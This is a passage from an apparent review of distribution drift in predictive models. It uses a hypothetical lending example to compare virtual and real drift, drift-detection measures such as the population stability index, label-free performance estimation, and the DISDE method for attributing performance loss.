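In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) strengthened Shimodaira's result for correctly specified models. Shimodaira had compared only weighted versions of maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable, and only in the limit of very large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues proved that, once the sample is large enough, no method can improve on the worst-case error of ordinary, unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Their proof covers a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters, including linear and logistic regression, and does not require the weights to be bounded.

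Virtual drift still has a cost in this setting. In linear regression with d independent inputs, each with variance 1 before and after the drift, the reducible loss grows roughly in proportion to

(d + ‖α‖²) / n

where n is the number of training cases and ‖α‖ is the distance by which the average input has moved. With ten inputs and a move of three standard deviations, the numerator rises from 10 to 19, so the loss nearly doubles. Predictions far from the bulk of the training data magnify small errors in the estimated slopes. However, this loss shrinks towards zero as the training sample grows, whereas the misspecified straight line would have an error of 1.34 on the new range however many old points the analyst had.

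The value of weighting therefore depends largely on how close the model comes to the true relationship. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately well specified. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) gives some support to this argument by showing that, for one flexible method, a well-specified model learns at the same rate with or without weights.

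Flexible models can also be misspecified, for example when a model can represent only smooth functions but the true relationship has a jump. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that in such cases kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of regression, converges to the wrong approximation for the new population unless the analyst uses weights. They accept that greater flexibility makes the problem smaller, and they cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a neural network early in training but made little difference once it had separated the classes. A two-input scorecard and a large neural network may therefore respond differently to the same virtual drift.

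Recent work tries to keep the benefit of weighting while adding less variance. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) compresses the inputs into a few learned features and calculates the weights from them. Inputs with the same features share an average weight, which evens out extreme values. The theory assumes that the features keep all the information in the inputs about the outcome.

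### Loss of calibration and loss of discrimination

Reducible loss can come from predictions at the wrong level or from a failure to tell different cases apart. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates the two. Let s be a case's predicted probability, c the true outcome rate among all cases with that prediction, and q the true rate given the case's full inputs. The expected Brier score is then

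E[(s − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

The three terms are calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Grouping loss arises when the model gives the same prediction to cases whose recorded inputs imply different risks.

The second lender, which asks applicants about job security, illustrates all three. Suppose it records the answers but still uses the first lender's model, which ignores them. Salaried applicants default at 3% in secure jobs and 23% in insecure ones, but the model predicts 5% for both. The downturn then raises the insecure share of salaried applicants from 10% to 35%.

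| | Before the downturn | After the downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0.0020 |
| Grouping loss | 0.0029 | 0.0073 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.0606 | 0.0902 |
| Brier score | 0.0635 | 0.0995 |

For this lender the drift is virtual, but the reducible loss still more than triples, from 0.0029 to 0.0093, because the model is misspecified. Raising the salaried prediction from 5% to 10% would remove the calibration loss but not the grouping loss. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) reports that Kull and Flach advised analysts to "train a new model" to reduce grouping loss. For the first lender, which never asked about job security, the same 0.0073 is part of the irreducible loss, and no model could remove it unless the lender collected a new input.

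The AUC, which measures discrimination, can improve while the Brier score gets worse. This happens in Case A, where the lender's AUC rises from 0.62 on the training data to 0.64. In Case B it falls to 0.54 because defaulters now resemble repayers more closely, but no model using only this one input could rank applicants better.

After the prior shift, the AUC is still 0.62, because it depends only on the make-up of the defaulters and of the repayers, and neither has changed. But this case has the largest reducible loss in the first table. The model understates every applicant's risk by about half, and a lender that monitored only the AUC would miss this.

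### Real drift that changes no decision

Many organisations use a predicted probability only to choose between two actions, so an error matters only if it puts someone on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the lender earns $120 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $880 on one that defaults. It breaks even at a default rate of 12%, because 0.88 × 120 = 0.12 × 880, so it accepts applicants with a predicted risk below 12%. With the original model, the lender therefore accepts salaried applicants and rejects self-employed ones.

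In Case B, the true risk of salaried applicants rises from 5% to 10%. The lender's expected profit on each of their loans falls from $70 to $20, but a perfectly updated model would make the same decisions, because 10% is still below the 12% cutoff and 15% is still above it. If the salaried default rate had risen to 14%, the old model would have kept accepting loans that lost $20 each on average, while an updated model would have rejected them.

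The same error can be harmless for one use of a model and harmful for another. If the lender also used the predictions to set interest rates or estimate its total losses, a forecast of 5% instead of 10% would make those rates and estimates too low. A marketing team that sends an offer to the 10,000 customers with the highest scores only needs the right customers at the top of its list. If every customer's chance of buying halved, their order would stay the same and the team would still choose the best 10,000, although it might no longer be worth contacting all of them.

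These examples conflict with the common rule of thumb that real drift harms a model and virtual drift does not. Bayram and colleagues come close to this view when they write that a change in P(Y|X) "directly affects the prediction performance" because the decision boundary has to move. In Case B the boundary does not have to move, whether the lender uses a 12% threshold or predicts the more likely outcome. Bayram and colleagues also describe a narrower type of drift, in which the most likely class changes for at least some inputs. The rule holds better for this type, at least for a model that only assigns classes, but Case B does not count as this type because repayment remains the more likely outcome for everyone.

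The rule holds for a model that has the exact probability for every input, when probabilities are what matter. Virtual drift then adds no reducible loss, and real drift always does if it affects inputs that still occur. In practice, models start with errors, and drift can make these larger or smaller. The badly calibrated model predicted 10% and 30% when the true default rates were 5% and 15%. After the prior shift, the true rates are about 10% and 28%. Its reducible loss falls from 0.0065 to 0.0001 because real drift has brought the true rates close to its predictions. Its Brier score still rises from 0.0700 to 0.1154, because the outcomes have become harder to predict. Hinder and colleagues describe the connection between real drift and a model's loss as "rather vague" and heavily dependent on the type of model and the setting.

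## Can drift be detected before the true outcomes are known?

An organisation can detect virtual drift as soon as new inputs arrive. To detect real drift that leaves the mix of inputs unchanged, it has to wait for outcomes or rely on assumptions about how the world is changing.

### How long the outcomes take

The true outcome is sometimes known within moments, as when a website records a click on an advert. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of tomorrow's share prices, which takes a day to check. Card fraud takes longer to confirm because someone has to dispute the payment and the bank has to investigate. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and, counting to the end of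 the loan, 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. According to Allison and colleagues, default usually means three missed payments within 12 months, which gives a delay of a year.

Suppose the default rate among the hypothetical lender's salaried applicants doubles in January. The first complete results for the affected loans arrive the following January, after the lender has spent a year approving loans with the old model. Error-rate monitors such as ADWIN have the same delay because they need those results to calculate the error rate.

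### Watching the inputs and the scores

In the meantime, the lender can compare recent applicants with those in the training data. The usual measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into bins, such as income bands or ranges of the model's score. The index compares each bin's share of recent cases, aᵢ, with its expected share, eᵢ, from the training data:

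PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so changes in different bins cannot cancel each other out. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one.

In Case A, the salaried share falls from 80% to 50%, and the PSI is

(0.5 − 0.8) ln(0.5/0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.141 + 0.275 = 0.416

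In Case B the mix stays at 80/20, so the PSI is 0. The lender's model gives each group its own score, so the PSI of the scores equals the PSI of the inputs. The table also includes the prior shift and the faulty application form that recorded some salaried applicants as self-employed.

| | PSI | Customary reading | The model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (virtual drift) | 0.416 | Substantial change | Still right |
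| Case B (real drift) | 0 | No change | Half the true rate for salaried applicants |
| Prior shift | 0.002 | No change | About half the true rate for everyone |
| Faulty form | 0.416 | Substantial change | Too high for applicants recorded as self-employed |

The alarm in Case A still has some use, because it warns the lender that overall defaults are likely to rise, and because a less accurate model might have done badly on the new mix. But a lender who relied on the PSI alone would rebuild a correct model in Case A and keep a wrong one in Case B.

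Lenders usually watch both the inputs and the scores, because a change can appear in one but not the other. Allison and colleagues point out that if one input shifts towards riskier values and another towards safer ones, the average predicted risk may hardly move. They also describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks every potential customer's credit file for a marketing campaign, each customer gains an enquiry. The PSI rises, but lenders cannot tell from it whether the customers themselves have changed or only their records.

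Checking inputs one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. An analyst can train a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones using all the inputs together. If its AUC on held-out cases is close to 0.5, the two sets look alike. In the lending example, the best possible AUC is 0.65 in Case A and 0.5 in Case B.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, show that one-variable tests can easily miss drift. They simulated two inputs whose individual distributions stayed the same while the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases from each period, tests on the separate inputs found no difference. Comparing how much each input contributed to the model's predictions revealed the change clearly. This method also ignores changes in inputs that the model does not use, which avoids some false alarms. However, it would detect nothing in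 Case B, because it uses only the inputs and the model.

### Where the thresholds come from

In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Allison and colleagues attribute the 0.1 and 0.25 thresholds for the population stability index to Lewis (1994). Yurdakul, in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018), objects that people use these thresholds without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss changes.

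Those rates depend on the number of cases and bins. Yurdakul and Naranjo later showed that, in large samples from an unchanged population, a rescaled PSI follows a chi-square distribution. If the analyst treats the training shares as exact, the PSI is multiplied by the number of new cases, and the degrees of freedom are one less than the number of bins. With ten bins and 100 new customers, the PSI would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time by chance. With 10,000 new customers, it would stay below 0.0017 in 95% of samples, so a real change could produce a PSI many times larger than chance would explain but still far below 0.1. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* also criticizes the rule for prompting rebuilding too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones.

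The index also becomes infinite if a bin has cases in one period and none in the other, for example when a new referring site appears in a shop's records. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) derives chi-square benchmarks for two related measures, one of which works with empty bins.

In large samples, however, a statistically significant shift can be too small to matter. Allison and colleagues consider a scorecard developed on equal numbers of men and women. If men make up 50.5% of the next 100,000 customers, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. The PSI is only 0.0001, and few lenders would care about the difference. One alternative in their review is for the lender to set the largest relative change it will tolerate in any group,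 with a stricter limit where a wrong scorecard would cost more.

Even with a better threshold, a test on the inputs would measure only how far they have moved. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) compared monitors on eight public datasets. The PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test easily detected changes in the inputs, but they raised too many false alarms to show when performance got worse. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of deployed supply-chain models, in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

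### Why real drift can leave no trace

A monitor that has no outcomes can use only the inputs and quantities calculated from them, including the model's scores. If P(X) does not change, the monitor's readings have the same distribution before and after the drift, so it raises alarms exactly as often as it would without drift. Collecting data on more applicants or using a more sophisticated monitor does not help.

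*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this result for models that rank shares. When only P(Y|X) changes, no summary of the model's own error estimates can detect the change better than chance. The paper does not present the general principle as new. It contrasts real drift with virtual drift, for which Hinder and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under broad conditions, there are universal detectors, which find any change in P(X) given enough data.

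Solozobov tested the limit on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years by the US lender Lending Club. The test added artificial drift to the data and tracked the PSI of the inputs, the PSI of the scores and two measures of the model's confidence. Altering the inputs raised the input PSI by up to 1.84. When only the relationship with the outcome changed, none of the four monitors moved in any period. This result was certain because none of them uses outcomes, and Solozobov calls it a "structural verification". A less predictable problem was that ordinary changes over the 11 years had already pushed the combined alarm to its maximum in the later periods, so new drift could not raise it.

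Real drift often comes with some change in the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts such mixed drift as detectable, and according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), unsupervised detectors rely on the assumption that real drift and input changes often occur together. But the size of the input change is a poor indicator of how much performance is lost. The prior shift doubles the default rate but produces a PSI of only 0.002, and the criminals' complete change of tactics in the earlier fraud example produces a PSI of about 0.0004.

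An organisation that records more information may detect a drift that another cannot. For the second lender, which asks about job security, the downturn in Case B produces a PSI of 0.316, well above the alarm threshold.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the limit on detecting drift also applies to measuring its effect. They proved that one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases only if the old data, the new inputs and some assumption about the drift together determine the new P(Y|X). In general, finding a given model's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model.

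In the lending example, the estimated default rate depends heavily on the type of drift assumed. Suppose the lender sees the salaried share fall from 80% to about 78%. If the drift is virtual, the two groups still default at 5% and 15%, and the overall rate is 7.2%. But the same fall fits a prior shift equally well, and in that case the overall rate has doubled to 14%.

Inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption. Case A cannot be a prior shift, because 57% of defaulters and 82% of repayers were salaried in the training data, and no mixture of those groups could be only 50% salaried. Even a lender that knew it faced a prior shift could estimate the default rate only roughly from this one input, because the default rate rises by about four points for each one-point fall in the salaried share, and that share typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance in a batch of 1,000 applicants.

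### Estimating performance without outcomes

Several methods try to estimate the model's performance directly, which requires an assumption. The simplest uses the model's confidence, the higher of the probabilities it assigns to the two outcomes. The lender's model always assigns the higher probability to repayment, 95% for salaried applicants and 85% for self-employed ones. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased as long as the model is still calibrated on the new cases.

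| | Average confidence | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 93% | 93% |
| Case A (virtual drift) | 90% | 90% |
| Case B (real drift) | 93% | 89% |
| Prior shift | 93% | 86% |

The method's estimate is exactly right in Case A, where the PSI gave a misleading alarm. In the other two cases it misses the decline because it relies on probabilities that have become wrong. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends the idea to other measures, such as the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. It uses calibrated probabilities to estimate the number of each kind of correct and incorrect prediction. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) warns that CBPE may understate a change in performance under concept drift, because it counts only the part caused by the new mix of cases.

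Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, estimates accuracy on new cases without assuming that the model's probabilities are correct. If a model was right about 93% of old cases, the analyst finds the confidence level that 93% of those cases exceeded. If only 88% of new cases exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy is 88%. The method relies on the share of cases above this level still matching the share the model predicts correctly. In tests on image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues found it two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

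The threshold method did less well in a simulation by Kivimäki and colleagues, who kept the confidence scores calibrated while gradually lowering the true accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. Average confidence followed the decline, while the threshold method increasingly underestimated the accuracy. The simulation favours average confidence because that method's main assumption is calibration, but it shows that the threshold method can fail even when the model's probabilities are right. Under pure real drift, the share of cases above the threshold does not change, so the estimate stays the same whatever happens to the true accuracy.

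Calibration can also fail under virtual drift if the model is misspecified. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called PAPE to correct for this. PAPE trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new and converts its output into importance weights. It then uses the weighted old cases to learn how often the outcome should now occur at each score, and estimates performance from these corrected probabilities.

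Suppose the second lender still uses the first lender's model, which ignores job security. After the downturn, the model's average confidence is still 93%. PAPE would give more weight to past borrowers with insecure jobs, raise the expected default rate among salaried applicants to 10%, and correctly estimate the model's accuracy at 89%. The first lender could not do the same, because its records do not show who has an insecure job.

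Białek and colleagues tested the methods on 959 combinations of a model and a dataset from US census records. They trained the models on data from 2015, fitted the estimation methods to data from 2016, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table gives each method's average error as a multiple of the random variation in performance between batches of that size.

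| Method | Error in estimating accuracy | Error in estimating AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Assume performance has not changed | 1.62 | 1.45 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If performance had varied only by chance, the assumption of no change would have had an error of about 0.8. PAPE came closest to that figure, but CBPE achieved most of the improvement without any weights. For small changes in performance, Białek and colleagues found the assumption of no change accurate enough. Three of the four work for NannyML, whose monitoring software includes CBPE, but they state plainly that PAPE "will not work under concept shift", by which they mean real drift. It also fails for inputs outside the range of the old data. The years they used include no shock like that of 2020.

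Other methods relax the assumption without removing it. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the overall outcome rate and a few inputs to change together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers population changes and data faults together. It notes that most earlier work relies on strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

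### Early signs and small samples

Missed first payments can give lenders early evidence about defaults. Suppose that 40% of eventual defaulters miss their first payment, compared with 1% of those who eventually repay. Among 800 new salaried borrowers, the original lender would expect about 24 to miss it. In Case B about 39 would, which is too many to attribute to chance. The lender could therefore detect within weeks a drift that the PSI would never show.

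An early sign, such as a missed first payment, is useful only if its link to the final outcome is stable. If borrowers lose their jobs in a downturn six months into the loan, their first payments will look normal. The payment pauses of 2020 made missed payments a poor guide to borrowers' finances when lenders most needed a reliable one.

According to Solozobov, the payment company Stripe uses customers' dispute activity as an early sign that a fraud model is getting worse. For models that rank shares, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* proposes using outcomes from the part of the forecast period that has already passed as an early signal. Some firms instead compare the predictions of several models, but models trained on the same old data can all become wrong in the same way and still agree.

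If true outcomes are expensive to obtain but not delayed, an organisation can pay to obtain a few. For example, a bank's investigators can examine a random sample of recent card payments without waiting for customers to complain. If the rate of an outcome rises from 5% to 10%, a random sample of about 180 cases gives an 80% chance of detecting the change, with less than a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a doubling in the rate of a rarer outcome requires a larger sample.

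How the organisation chooses which cases to collect outcomes for also matters. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes a two-stage approach that saves money by requesting outcomes only after a first test signals a possible change. If that test uses unlabelled data, it will miss pure real drift, and the second stage will start only by chance. CDSeer, the detector in *Time to Retrain?*, also needs outcomes for only some cases, but it is designed to detect real drift even when the inputs stay the same.

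Sampling is less useful to a lender, because no expert can tell whether a new borrower will default next year. The lender can make some loans with shorter terms or follow a sample of borrowers more closely, but those borrowers may differ from the rest. It also sees no repayment record for the people it rejects.

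## How much do models degrade in practice, and which kind of drift is to blame?

In published tests, ageing models show anything from no consistent loss of performance to a fall almost to the level of random guessing. The main evidence that real drift causes most of this loss comes from comparisons between places, but the few comparisons over time suggest that it does not.

### How much models lose

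In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) simulated what happens when a model is trained once and never updated. They paired each of 32 datasets with four common types of model: ridge regression (a linear method), random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. For each of the 128 pairs, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each time training the model on the year of data before a random date and testing it on data from a random number of days later. They then divided the mean squared error on the later data by the error at the time of training. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

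That figure is hard to interpret because the paper sets no threshold for degradation. It describes some models whose error rose gradually, some that failed suddenly after performing well for a long time, and some whose typical error stayed steady while the gap between their better and worse results widened. The only numerical criterion, a ratio below 2, appears later and covers two sample datasets. A combination whose error rose by 10% may therefore count the same as one whose error grew tenfold.

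The datasets are also a narrow sample. Fifteen cover flight delays at US airports, 11 the closing prices of individual shares, four patients' waiting times and two the weather in Basel. None concerns credit or marketing. The same storm can delay flights at several airports, and the share prices follow the same market, so the 128 combinations amount to far fewer independent tests.

A rising error ratio doesn't prove that a model has become wrong. In Case A of the invented lending example, even a model that is still right would have a ratio of 1.38.

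A model's age alone did not always predict its error well. In some of the flight and hospital datasets, error rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, so a model could predict better a year after training than six months after.

*AI Gone Astray* (2022) gives a more dramatic example from medicine, using replicas of commercial models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One replica's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, barely better than random ranking. This was the most notable decline, and only some of the replicas degraded.

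At the other extreme, a large fraud dataset showed no consistent loss of performance. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) screened five candidate datasets for a shift that measurably harmed a model, in order to compare updating policies on them. One was IEEE-CIS, a public set of 590,000 transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 0.1% level found that 190 of its 428 inputs had shifted between the first and second halves of the data, whereas chance alone would flag fewer than one. Yet the loss of performance was absent or inconsistent, depending on which periods Dasari compared.

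With nearly 300,000 transactions in each half, even very small shifts are detectable, so many of the 190 may be too small to matter. The absence of a performance loss is also inconclusive, because a model that labelled every transaction legitimate would be 96.5% accurate. If the screening relied on accuracy, as the rest of the study does, accuracy might barely have fallen even if fraudsters had changed their tactics completely.

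Loans from Lending Club passed the same screening because Dasari found enough loss of performance between loans from different years, paired across the lender's changes in underwriting policy between 2012 and 2016. Only one other candidate passed, a set of network-intrusion records. Since the search was for datasets with a visible loss, it can't establish how common such losses are, but it does show that models don't always lose performance on timestamped data with shifting inputs.

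### Can a model age without drift?

Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, which can trigger it but not entirely explain it. They chose datasets with no abrupt changes in the outcome, yet many models still got worse. Other models stayed accurate for years although the data visibly drifted. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while ridge regression, trained and tested on the same data, remained accurate. They also trained models at random dates, which they say minimises the influence of overall drift in the data.

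These results show that the amount of drift doesn't determine the loss, but not that a model can get worse without drift. However old a fixed model is, its expected loss changes only if P(X, Y) changes. Choosing outcomes without abrupt changes mainly rules out sudden jumps in P(Y). Slow changes are still possible, as are changes in P(Y|X) that don't affect the overall level of the outcome. Random starting dates don't remove drift either, because each model is still applied to data from a later period than its training data.

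The contrast between the two models has a simpler explanation. Suppose tomorrow's share price is usually close to today's, and this relationship never changes. A linear model can learn the relationship and apply it at any price. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price above the highest one it has seen. If the share price climbs steadily, the forest's error grows while the linear model's does not. This is virtual drift acting on a misspecified model, as with the straight line fitted to a curve.

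Error could rise even without a change in P(X, Y), because neighbouring days resemble each other. A test set from just after the training period is therefore unusually easy and makes a new model look better than it is. Its error would then rise for a while and level off. Vela and colleagues may have picked up some of this effect, since their shortest intervals allowed the training and test periods to touch or slightly overlap. But it could hardly explain errors that began to rise sharply after a year of accurate predictions.

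### Dividing a loss between virtual and real drift

To find out which kind of drift caused a loss of performance, an analyst would ideally change the inputs while holding their relationship to the outcome fixed, and then do the reverse. But old and new cases can be compared only where their inputs overlap. If all the old borrowers were under 30 and all the new ones are over 50, the analyst can't tell from these data whether borrowers over 50 used to behave differently.

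Cai and colleagues deal with this in a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It uses a shared distribution of inputs, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both periods:

s(x) ∝ p_old(x) × p_new(x) / (p_old(x) + p_new(x))

Let R_old(x) be the model's average loss on old cases with inputs x, and R_new(x) its average loss on new cases with the same inputs. The total change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

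1. E_shared[R_old] − E_old[R_old], the effect of moving from the old mix of inputs to the shared one
2. E_shared[R_new − R_old], the effect of the change in P(Y|X)
3. E_new[R_new] − E_shared[R_new], the effect of moving from the shared mix to the new one

The first and third terms measure virtual drift, and the second measures real drift. In the lending example, suppose Cases A and B happen together. The salaried share falls from 80% to 50%, and the salaried default rate rises from 5% to 10%. The shared mix is 68% salaried, and the model stays the same.

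| | Salaried share | Salaried default rate | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old applicants | 80% | 5% | 0.0635 | |
| Shared mix, old default rates | 68% | 5% | 0.0729 | +0.0094 |
| Shared mix, new default rates | 68% | 10% | 0.1036 | +0.0307 |
| New applicants | 50% | 10% | 0.1100 | +0.0064 |

Real drift accounts for 0.0307 of the total rise of 0.0465, or 66%. With dozens of inputs, an analyst can't work out the shared mix by hand, so she trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and gives more weight to the cases it can't easily assign to either period. She needs outcomes from both periods, though often fewer new ones than training a new model would require.

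Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew what the method should find. In the first test, they trained a model in West Virginia, used it in Maryland, and deliberately left education out of the model's inputs, although it affects employment and differs between the states. In the other two, they trained models only or mostly on people aged 25 or under and used them on everyone. The table gives the accuracy lost to each cause, in percentage points.

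| Test | Old mix to shared mix | Changed relationship | Shared mix to new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Trained only on people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained mostly on people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The method identified the right kind of drift each time, and the standard errors, mostly below one point, are small enough to support this. Each diagnosis also led to a repair. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. For the model trained mostly on young people, reweighting the old data raised it from 69% to 80%.

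The last repair needed only reweighting, even though most of the loss was in the third term, which Cai and colleagues associate with unfamiliar cases and the need for new data. They accept that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

### What the attribution leaves out

When real and virtual drift occur together, the division between them also depends on a convention. In the combined lending example, real drift would account for 48% of the rise if an analyst changed the whole mix first and then the default rates, but 77% if she changed the default rates first. This choice can therefore determine whether real drift is said to have caused more than half of a loss. DISDE's figure of 66% falls between these two because its shared mix lies between the old and new mixes. Cai and colleagues report that other definitions of the shared mix rarely altered their conclusions,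 and the two alternatives they list would give 63% and 69% here.

The attribution also doesn't show how much an update would recover, because it divides up the whole loss, including the irreducible part. In the combined example, a model with the exact new default rates would lower the Brier score only from 0.1100 to 0.10875, which is about 3% of the deterioration, and the rest is irreducible.

DISDE can compare only two distributions at a time, and it fails if their inputs do not overlap. If a lender included the calendar date among the inputs, for example, last year's data and this year's would not overlap at all. DISDE also works only for losses that are averages over individual cases. This excludes the AUC, which many lenders use, because it compares pairs of cases.

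### Differences between places

Liu and colleagues, whose census experiment in California and Puerto Rico was described earlier, applied DISDE on a large scale. They compared models across US states, cities and years, using data on income, house moves, public health insurance, taxi journeys and road accidents. They found that changes in P(Y|X) accounted for most large performance losses.

The study puts the share of large accuracy losses caused mainly by a change in P(Y|X) at 80% in its introduction and 87.2% in its main text and appendix. According to the appendix, among the source-target pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, a change in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of the loss in 70.2%. The main text describes all 169 pairs in the study as having large losses, but the appendix shows that this total includes pairs with small losses.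 Only three of the 169 pairs compared different years.

The appendix also covers a larger set of comparisons and uses a lower threshold of 5 points. The table totals the appendix's results by dataset. It leaves out accident models trained in California because the published entry lists 31 large losses in a test on only 13 states.

| Outcome predicted | Compared | Pairs losing over 5 points | Mainly a changed relationship |
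|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | States | 69 | 67 |
| Same address a year ago | States | 99 | 84 |
| Public health insurance | States | 115 | 104 |
| Taxi journey over 30 minutes | Cities | 5 | 4 |
| Severe road accident | States | 25 | 12 |
| Public health insurance | Years | 4 | 0 |

Between places, a changed relationship was the main cause in 271 of 313 pairs (87%). This is strong evidence that a model built in one state can fail in another because people with the same recorded characteristics have different outcomes there. The evidence is more relevant to a bank taking its scorecard to a new country than to one that keeps using it at home, because laws, languages and housing markets usually differ less from one year to the next than between California and Puerto Rico.

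Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) have since retitled the study *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* and, by its August 2025 revision, had expanded it to eight datasets and 172 pairs. They still find that changes in P(Y|X) are the most prevalent kind of shift, and they also find that algorithms designed to withstand distribution shifts performed no better than ordinary ones.

Adding a missing input can work better than using a more sophisticated algorithm. Including English-language ability removed most of the performance loss between California and Puerto Rico. To find this input, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to each place, weighted both towards the mix of people the two places shared, and looked for the people on whom the models disagreed most. These were largely college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Because such jobs depend on communication,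 the researchers suspected that language mattered and went back to the census for a question about it.

The same input made no significant difference when Liu and colleagues moved the California model to South Dakota. Adding a missing variable helps only if that variable is what differs between the two populations, and someone has to guess which variable to add. If the guess is wrong, collecting new outcomes can still help. In Puerto Rico, adding 250 cases from the group on which the models disagreed improved accuracy more than adding 250 random cases. Liu and colleagues present all this as an illustration rather than a rigorous test.

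### Changes over time

The study's comparisons over time gave the opposite result. Liu and colleagues trained models on New York data from 2010 to predict who had public health insurance. By 2017 accuracy had fallen by 6.4 points, and they attributed only 13% of this, or about 0.8 points, to a change in P(Y|X). The total loss was too small to be included in the 87.2% calculation. They also tested the models on data from 2014 and 2021, and ran the same comparisons in California. Accuracy fell by more than 5 points in four of the six comparisons, and the main cause in all four was a change in the inputs.

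Four losses from one dataset can't establish that virtual drift usually dominates over time. The result is also surprising, because both states expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, in 2014. One would expect such a reform to change who has public insurance among people with the same recorded characteristics. The dataset includes only people with incomes below $30,000, and because that limit is fixed, it takes in a different part of the population as wages rise, which may have contributed to the change in inputs. Still, these are the study's only comparisons over time, and they don't support applying its headline figure to an ageing model.

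The type of drift also affected how well a model's performance on the old data predicted its performance on the new data. Liu and colleagues tried 22 methods with up to 200 settings each. Accuracy on the old data explained about 75% of the variation in accuracy on the new data between 2010 and 2017, but only 19% between California and Puerto Rico. A team that chose the insurance model with the best results in 2010 would therefore probably have had a reasonably good one for 2017, even though all the models got worse.

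Most public datasets can't be used to measure how models degrade over time. *TabReD* (2024) reviewed the datasets used to compare models for tabular data and found 53 that might contain drift because they were collected over a period. Only 15 of these had the timestamps needed to train a model on earlier cases and test it on later ones. A random split puts old and new cases in both the training and the test data, so it doesn't test the model on a period it hasn't seen.

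*TabReD* therefore assembled eight timestamped datasets from industry and public competitions. One of them, Ecom Offers, is a marketing dataset about offers to online shoppers. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) labels it an "extreme shift", though the label doesn't distinguish virtual from real drift.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used these datasets to study how the age of the training data affects predictions. Developers usually hold back some data, called validation data, to choose between versions of a model. *TabReD* followed the common practice of holding back the most recent cases before the test period, since they should resemble the future most closely, but this kept those cases out of training. When Cai and Ye chose the validation data at random, so that some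 recent cases went into training, the models did significantly better on later data.

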